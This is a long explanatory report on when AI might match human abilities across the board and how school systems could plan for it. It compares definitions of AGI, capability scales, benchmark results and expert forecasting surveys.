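# When AI might match human thinking across the board, and how schools should plan for it

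## What it means to forecast human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the whole range of cognitive abilities, from understanding language to learning an unfamiliar job. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they define that term differently. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, and the timelines of well-informed people differ by decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a central estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These forecasts are for different events, which may account for some of the gap. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought,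 the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two views and argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down.

School systems need to consider when human-level AI might arrive because they prepare children for lives that extend decades ahead. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039 and may still be working in the 2080s. *Evolving AI capabilities and the school curriculum* (Fuster Rabella, 2025) says schooling has to prepare people for "their present and future", and any curriculum for the future rests on some guess about what that future will be. *The Future of AI in Education* (Hamilton, Wiliam and Hattie, 2023) noted that even the more cautious forecasters mostly expected AGI before 2040, about when the toddlers of 2023 would finish high school. Later dates matter too, because the five-year-old of 2026 will be in mid-career in the 2060s. The World Economic Forum's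 *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) drew on three older surveys in which more than half of the experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving before some point in that decade. No date settles what schools should teach, and Fuster Rabella is firm that this is a choice about values, which can't be made by measuring AI. But planners need some view of the dates to know which futures that choice has to allow for.

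### What a machine would have to match

Computers have long been able to beat people at single tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Hamilton and colleagues recall that many people still doubted that a machine would ever think as generally as humans do. They had good reason, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and getting better at chess would never have taught it to read a letter.

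Exam results are harder to interpret, because exams were written to test people. AI systems have passed the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions all day. A person who can pass the exam has usually also learned much of the reading, drafting and judgement that legal work needs, so examiners can leave most of that untested. An AI system can pass without having those other skills, so the same mark is weaker evidence that it has them.

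A list gives a better idea of what "the whole range" involves. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compares the education systems of its member countries, published one in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025). It has nine entries:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and critical thinking
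- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation (handling objects)
- robotic intelligence

Each ability has a scale of five levels. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists have already solved, such as retrieving pages with a search engine, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. AI is rated at a level only if it performs robustly and reliably there, so an occasional brilliant result does not count. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Its experts placed the AI of November 2024 between levels 2 and 3, a rating that is now more dated than the scales themselves.

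AI advances faster on some abilities than on others, so forecasting when it will match people on all nine means forecasting when the slowest will reach human level. By then, machines will probably be far beyond people on several of the others, as they already are at recalling facts, so there may never be a day when AI and people are equal. The ratings also describe the best systems in each field, which may be separate machines, and the OECD warns that abilities built for narrow uses may not combine easily into one general system.

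The threshold also has no sharp edge. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing towards it notice a haze that gradually thickens, but they can't identify the step at which they enter the cloud. The idea of being "inside the cloud" was still useful when they were planning the route and deciding to bring ropes, though it is least useful at the boundary. Ord thinks that AI has reached the haze. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current systems already qualify as AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything about how the technology will develop and still name different years.

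### A forecast as a spread of years

Nobody knows what year AI will reach human level, so a careful forecast spreads probability over many possible years instead of naming one. This spread is called a probability distribution. A forecaster could make one with 100 counters, each worth 1%, and a row of boxes, one for every year from now on. She puts more counters in the boxes for years she finds more likely. The box with the most counters is her most likely year, or mode. Her median year is the one whose box holds the fiftieth counter, counting from the earliest box. She thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Her 80% interval runs from the year of the tenth counter to the year of the ninetieth, leaving out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of her forecast.

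Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known voice for early dates, has published a probability distribution for when AI might become "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The Forethought essay gives his figures as of early 2026. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by the end of that year. His cumulative probability reaches 10% in 2027, 50% in 2030 and 90% sometime after 2050.

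A single forecast can give 2028 as the most likely year, 2030 as the median, and a date after 2050 as the far end of its 80% interval. Years that have already passed can't be assigned any probability, so the chance of an early arrival is concentrated in a few years. Late arrival has no such limit. Progress might stall for lack of money, chips or ideas, and a forecaster who allows for that has to spread some probability thinly over several decades. This long tail makes the median later than the most likely year, and the far end of the 80% interval later still.

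If Kokotajlo moved each of his last ten counters a hundred years further out, his most likely year, median and 80% interval would not change. His average would move ten years later, because those counters hold a tenth of the weight. The median is the safer summary because a few guesses about the remote future can dominate an average.

Even a median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord complains that if Kokotajlo said "four years", nearly everyone would hear "between three and five", though Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance to the next year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. The most likely period also depends on whether the forecast is grouped by year or by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. His most likely single year falls in the current term, but his most likely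 term is the next one. A government that prepared only for the next term would, by his estimates, have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord's own distribution is wider. He forecasts what he calls transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if their goals were wrong and that double the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. In August 2026 Robert Wiblin, who had interviewed him, reported the same median and said Ord could not rule out the next nine months. Even with so wide a range, the forecast gives decision-makers figures they can use, including a 10% chance within about three years and a 50% chance within about twelve.

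### Capability, adoption and jobs

People often confuse forecasts of AI capability, adoption and effects on jobs. A capability forecast is about when AI could do a task. An adoption forecast is about when people and organisations will use it for that task. A jobs forecast is about when that use will change how many people an occupation employs, or what they do all day. These dates may be many years apart.

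Expert surveys mostly ask about capability. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), asked researchers in 2023 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It instructed them to "Think feasibility, not adoption." For narrower tasks, the survey defined something as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. The pooled answers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. A separate question, about when machines could take over every occupation, produced an even chance only by 2116. That question also instructed researchers to ignore adoption, so neither date is a forecast of employment.

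*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effects on society into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations, laws and customs adapt to them. Different obstacles slow each stage. A model that usually gets a task right may still fail too often to sell as a product, users need time to learn, and a firm may have to reorganise itself before it gains much, as factories did when they switched to electricity. As a rough measure of the distance from capability to effect, Narayanan notes that when perhaps 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text and images), it figured in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

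Radiology shows why forecasts of AI's capability, its adoption and its effect on jobs need to be kept separate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", since AI would plainly outdo them within five years. He was not far wrong about capability, as Narayanan knows of no identified ability at which radiologists still beat the machines. Hospitals have also adopted the technology. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology. Yet according to the magazine Prospect, the clinic had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, and he has since withdrawn the prediction. One hospital is thin evidence, and it might have hired more of everyone as it grew. Still, a medical school that had followed Hinton's advice would have closed training places because of a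 forecast about capability, when it needed one about jobs.

People disagree about how long the gaps between capability, adoption and jobs will last. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the causes of delay lie in institutions and human habits, so no improvement in AI's technical design can remove them. The opposing view, which they associate with the race to build AGI, is that a sufficiently capable system would overcome these barriers. If that is right, the three dates could fall close together. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires, and finds that current systems come closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. It adds that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

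The three dates also need not follow a fixed order. Jobs can change before human-level AI arrives, because a system that matches people on only a few abilities can change the work that depends on those abilities. Hamilton and colleagues told teachers in 2023 that even if AGI took several decades, the yearly improvements along the way would probably be disruptive.

### Where the dates come from, and what to do with them

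Published dates for human-level AI come from three kinds of source. Expert surveys pool many AI researchers' answers to the same questions; Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Trend models extend the past growth of something measurable, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, to a level that the modeller equates with human ability. Forecasting panels and platforms collect probabilities from people who forecast regularly, either a group that the organisers have picked or, as on the website Metaculus, anyone who wants to take part.

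A school system planner first has to define human-level AI, because forecast dates cannot be compared or checked unless the event is defined. The planner then gathers dates from surveys, models and panels, and finds out how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out. Some forecasts will still disagree, so the planner has to combine them into one distribution and compare it with the time spans of schooling, such as the years a child spends in class and the years a new curriculum takes to reach the classroom. The planner uses that comparison to choose a plan and decide what to teach.

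## Deciding what counts as matching human abilities

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for machines that could take over every occupation were nearly 70 years apart, although the wording of the two questions differs much less than that gap suggests. Anyone collecting forecasts for a school system therefore has to check what each forecast is predicting before using its date. They also have to choose their own target, because one that suits an economist or an AI laboratory may be a poor guide to what ten-year-olds should learn.

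### Doing people's work

The HLMI question was about tasks, while the question that produced the later date was about occupations. Grace and colleagues called an occupation fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, the same test that HLMI applies to every task. They defined "full automation of labour" as the point when every occupation meets that test. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore any part of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Since they aren't, at least part of the gap probably comes from how respondents reacted to the wording.

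Both definitions cover physical work, because "every task" includes fitting pipes and lifting patients. Both also include price, so a machine that taught reading as well as a good teacher but cost ten times her salary would not count. Either date could therefore fall well after machines can do most of the thinking that schools train people for.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Its definition of AGI leaves out physical work but sets a much higher standard for the rest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person meets that standard, since a top lawyer is not also a top translator, accountant and software engineer. A system as good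 as the average worker in every office job would fall far short of it, though such a system would surely matter to schools. The institute asks for the chance that most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the outcome depends on their judgement rather than a fixed test.

### Passing a fixed set of tests

The forecasting website Metaculus needs questions that someone can settle, and its two best-known questions on AGI are lists of tests. A "weakly general" AI has to be a single system that can do all of the following:

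- pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell machine from person, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
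- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain an exam answer or describe what it is doing in the game.

The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder. The conversation lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. The system must score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large multiple-choice test covering school, university and professional knowledge. It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to use a suitable robot to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 as the forecasters' date for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the general system.

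Fixed tests stop people from changing the criteria later, but a single odd requirement can determine the date on which AI passes. A system could do original mathematics and still fail to count as weakly general because its developers had included too many SAT papers in its training data. Knowing when a robot will build a model Ferrari is also little help to someone revising a history curriculum.

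### Levels and domains

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. It rates the chatbots of the time as "Emerging," the level below "Competent." A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A forecaster who uses these levels has to name a level as well as a year, so readers can see when one date refers to "Competent" AGI and another to "Expert."

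This ladder has several levels of performance but only two of breadth, "narrow" and "general". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* makes the more practical objection that "outperforms 100% of humans" is abstract and hard to measure.

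Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make the idea measurable in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from ability test results. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests for each, and made each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, and the table below shows each model's score out of 10 for each ability.

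| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

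The total score more than doubled in about two years, but the scores in four of the ten rows changed little or not at all. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, which every pupil does daily.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, says one strength of this definition is that psychologists had already settled its structure, so a developer can't pass by picking the abilities its system is best at. It also finds the definition unclear on whether performing well when prompted is enough. That matters in a school, where much of the work is noticing what needs doing. The list is also purely cognitive. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from their original list. *Measuring Progress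 Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, argues that existing tests still miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### What an average conceals

An AI system that scored 95% in nine domains and 10% in a tenth would average 86.5%, the same as a system that scored 86.5% in all ten. But the first system would be excellent at most things and nearly helpless at one, while the second would be fairly good at everything.

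*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Low scores pull other averages down more. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives the uneven system about 76%. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, gives about 51%. The system's lowest score is 10%. GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero because one of its scores is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

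Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes this objection with a similar case. A system that scored 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would still earn nine points towards AGI for speed, though it could retain nothing between sessions. He adds that many current models compensate by processing a great deal of text at once or by looking things up, which imitates lasting memory without providing it.

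Whether the uneven system counts as human-level depends on whether the definition covers "most" abilities or "every" ability:

- For Hendrycks and colleagues, 86.5% is not AGI, since they reserve the term for 100%. But the figure makes the system look nearly finished, and it doesn't reveal that one ability is almost missing.
- "Competent" AGI on the DeepMind ladder may be within reach, because it requires median performance on most tasks. The 95% scores would have to be at least as good as a median skilled adult's, and the weak domain could not be the learning of new skills.
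- HLMI and full automation of labour are out of reach if any task or occupation depends on the weak domain. The 10% settles the matter, whatever the average.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's standard could tolerate 10% only in an ability that no office job needs, such as handling objects. The other nine scores would also have to mean better work than a 90th-percentile professional's.
- The rule that Metaculus applies to its multiple-choice test, 90% on average and no subject below 75%, would reject the system twice over. Its list for weakly general AI might let the system through if none of the four tests touched the weak domain.
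- The OECD's suggested mark of human-level AI, level 5 on all nine of its scales, rules out any serious weakness.

Which ability is weak also matters for a school. A tutoring system with no lasting memory would not remember its pupils from one day to the next. A system that could not handle objects could not run a nursery, though it could still mark essays.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD built its scales for education and labour policy, so they come closer than the other definitions to what a school planner needs. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on them, and another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024. Each scale combines several aspects of an ability. The social interaction scale, for instance, covers seven, including remembering people, reading emotions and solving social problems. The experts rate AI using formal tests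 where these exist, then competitions and studies of individual systems, and fill the gaps with their own judgement. The gaps are largest for creativity and social interaction, which have few formal tests.

The table shows their November 2024 ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, along with the main obstacles to reaching the next level or the reasons for the rating.

| Ability | Level (of 5) | What lay behind the rating |
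|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning and invented facts held systems back |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of past exchanges, poor social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Older rule-based programs earned the level; language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | A game-playing program earned the level; language models were typically at 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Systems struggled to judge their own knowledge |
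| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Systems did not learn steadily from experience of the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects caused failures |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms needed tidy, controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots could not reliably do multi-step tasks or work with people |

No single machine had this profile. The 3 for creativity came from Google's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and other board games but can't hold a conversation. *From PISA to AI*, a post by the OECD team, puts language models on their own at level 1 for problem solving, below old-fashioned rule-based programs. A planner who read the nine numbers as a description of a 2024 chatbot would overrate it.

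A 3 also doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The OECD says the ratings cluster at 2 and 3 partly because the designers put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and those still to come at the top. The distance from 3 to 4 may be much greater than from 2 to 3, and an average of the nine levels would mean very little. The scales are not fully consistent with one another either. Systems stop inventing facts at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may need to bring these into line.

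The technical volume contains a draft of a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release. Charles Fadel, in *Why education systems need to anticipate the AGI revolution*, notes that some people think AGI should be conscious or self-aware. Schools can leave that dispute open, because knowing whether a machine is conscious would not settle whether it can teach a topic such as fractions.

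The OECD released the scales as a trial version in June 2025 and planned to first update the ratings in early 2026. The project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, shows a new measure of occupations published in May 2026 but no new ratings. The existing ratings, from late 2024, leave out later "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) still started from those ratings in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper. They sketched four futures and scored each on the nine scales. In the one where progress stalls, the 2030 scores are the same as in 2024. In the fastest, AI equals or surpasses people on most or all of the scales. They also describe a "Forgetful AI" and a "Digital-Only AI", since some abilities could fall behind while the rest advance.

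The OECD's new AI exposure measure covers about 900 occupations and uses a gap index to show how far AI falls short of each one's requirements. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the totals for groups of occupations. Office and administrative work has a gap of 0.8, production 2.0, food preparation and serving 2.5, and sales 2.6. Education and legal work both have a gap of 5.8, and community and social services have the largest, at 6.4. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work into computing, mathematics, business and finance.

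Factory work has a small gap even though robots were rated only level 2, because many factories already provide the tidy surroundings such robots need. AI can therefore come close to meeting a job's requirements without coming close to human ability. The index has the same weaknesses as the scales, including their uneven steps, so a gap of 5.8 is not necessarily seven times as large as a gap of 0.8.

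### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

AI test scores have risen considerably since the OECD's experts made their ratings. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled to be extremely hard for AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. The model then solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong systems. These results are strong evidence about AI's ability in mathematics but little evidence about its ability to manage a classroom, so planners should be wary of generalizing from them.

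ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. It places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores came from runs with different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

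The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models. The difference of 37.2 percentage points comes from the surrounding software, so "what the AI can do" depends on whether that software counts as part of the AI. Schools buy products that include such software, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously. But software that works well in these games may not work well in a tutoring product, so the higher figure may not apply there.

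AI is still weak at long, open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they show that a system can carry out the steps of a project and still produce research that experts won't accept. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The evidence on other abilities is older. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, listed continual learning, physical tasks and social interaction in changing situations among the areas where people were still ahead.

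Some people conclude from this record that AGI has already arrived. The article in *Nature* argued this in February 2026, before most of these results existed. The view is easier to defend if we judge machines the way we judge people. A person who can't draw or forgets names still counts as generally intelligent, and no individual comes close to matching every expert. By that standard, a system that can discuss law, write software and prove theorems has more than enough breadth.

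Some people, including Toby Ord, reply that the bar should be somewhat higher. Another reply concerns reliability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In September 2026, Marcus disputed that Astra qualifies, the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" should mean, and schools would have to deal with the same machines whichever side was right.

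### One threshold or many abilities

A single threshold has the advantage that forecasters have estimated when AI might reach it, and a planner needs a threshold to use those published forecasts. She has much less information about separate abilities, since Hobbs and colleagues give scores for 2030 but attach no probabilities to the futures they describe.

The most suitable definition for schools is AI that matches a well-educated adult in every cognitive ability, with a minimum for each so that a high average can't hide a gap. Few published dates are for exactly that event, but dates for existing definitions can provide earlier and later bounds. HLMI is harder to reach because it adds physical work and low cost, so a consistent forecaster should put human-level AI no later than HLMI. Metaculus's weakly general AI is easier to reach, apart from its requirements about training data and video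 games, so its date should normally be earlier. These bounds only work within one person's or one group's forecasts, because two groups may disagree about the technology as well as the definition.

A threshold is much less useful for deciding what to change in schools. Fadel argues that narrow definitions of AGI overlook emotional and physical abilities, which schools also develop. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, wants governments to anticipate how AI's capabilities will develop so that they don't have to adapt the curriculum after each new tool appears. That requires knowing which abilities are advancing, since mathematics departments had reason to reconsider their homework long before any machine could comfort an upset child.

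The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* shows how tracking AI's progress by ability would work for one part of a teacher's job, adapting lessons to pupils' different needs and interests. The OECD tentatively puts the requirements at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. The November 2024 ratings put AI two levels short in language and problem solving, and three short in social interaction. Even if newer systems have closed the gap in problem solving, the task still depends on language and social interaction.

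Tracking AI's progress on each ability separately has drawbacks. The OECD's experience suggests that keeping the ratings current is slow work, and nine trends are harder to explain to parents and ministers than one date. A school system can limit the burden by following only the abilities that its next decisions depend on. For each one, it would record the latest evidence, its date, and whether it came from a laboratory test or ordinary classroom use.

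## Asking experts for dates

After choosing a threshold, a planner needs estimates of when AI might reach it. The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same over the first three rounds, so changes in the answers should mostly reflect changes in opinion.

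The 2047 date for HLMI comes from the 2023 round. Each respondent gave three numbers, and the researchers combined more than 5,000 of these into a single curve and read the date off it, so 2047 could have come out even if no respondent named it. Some of the researchers' choices in this process strongly affect the result.

### From answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues invited more than 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% took part. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers put most questions to only some of the respondents, so 1,714 people answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about the full automation of labour.

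The survey asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person's answers gave three points on a curve showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time.

The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two points but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some bad fits. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Using more flexible curves that match all three points exactly hardly changed the combined result.

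Grace and colleagues combined the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year. The table shows this for three imaginary respondents. Their answers are the 85th-percentile, median and 15th-percentile answers that Adamczewski found among people who were asked about fixed years.

| Respondent | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 75% | 95% |
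| Middle | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Late | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| **Average** | **20%** | **36%** | **52%** |

The average reaches 50% a little before year 40, close to the middle respondent's date. But its 20% chance within ten years comes almost entirely from the early respondent, since the other two average only 5%. The survey's published 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may likewise come mostly from respondents who expect it early. The median respondent put the 10% mark five years ahead (2028) under one form of the question and ten years ahead (2033) under the other.

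Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be much worse. Among people who were given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people wrote very large numbers. Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. His method gives a steeper curve, with less weight on very early and very late dates.

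### What researchers have answered since 2012

An earlier survey, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also called this HLMI, though it is an easier target than the one AI Impacts later used. Respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine, from a menu that ran from 2012 to 5000, or ticked "never". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an overall median of 2040 for the 50% probability.

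The median date varied by group. People who had attended AGI conferences gave 2040, and participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited authors in the field both gave 2050. People who attend AGI conferences probably take the prospect more seriously than most of their colleagues, which may explain their earlier date.

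AI Impacts first surveyed authors from two leading conferences in 2016. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019) reports that the survey drew 352 replies, which overall gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. The table compares this survey with the three later rounds.

| Date of survey | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
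|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date barely moved in the first six years, and a separate survey in 2019 also found no clear change. In that survey, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*) repeated the question to 49 people who had answered it in 2016. Their combined date went from 2062 to 2076, but the difference between the two sets of answers was not statistically significant. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who replied cannot explain any difference, though 49 people are too few to reveal anything but a large shift.

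The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six publications instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this change had no notable effect on opinion. The expected dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have decided that the last steps to HLMI would follow more quickly once AI could do these tasks. Or they may never have held firm views about HLMI, so a year of striking news moved their answers a long way.

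The fourth round of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents now gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, 18 years after the survey, compared with 45 years in the 2016 round.

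The 2042 date was therefore 21 months old when it appeared. The researchers answered before FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 existed, so they could not take into account AI systems' progress on those tests. Many would probably give an earlier date today, but nobody can work out how much earlier from the trend in the table, because the answers stayed the same for six years and then jumped.

### How the wording moves the date

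In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, at about 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years ahead, at about 2057. The researchers assigned the two forms at random and gave them equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. The published date of 2047 combines the two answers, and the gap between them is larger than the drop in the combined forecast from 2022 to 2023. That drop still looks like a real change of opinion, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

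The gap between the dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour is much bigger, although the two milestones are nearly equivalent. Among respondents asked when each would reach a fixed probability, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Those asked how likely each was within a fixed number of years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years but full automation only a 10% chance within 50. The gap between the combined dates was more than 60 years in each of the first three surveys and 56 years in the fourth.

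Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to several differences between the questions:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious.
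- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

Respondents also disagreed sharply about full automation. Adamczewski looked at the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100, and found one large group near zero and another near 100%. The date of 2116 falls between the two groups, so it doesn't describe either group's view well.

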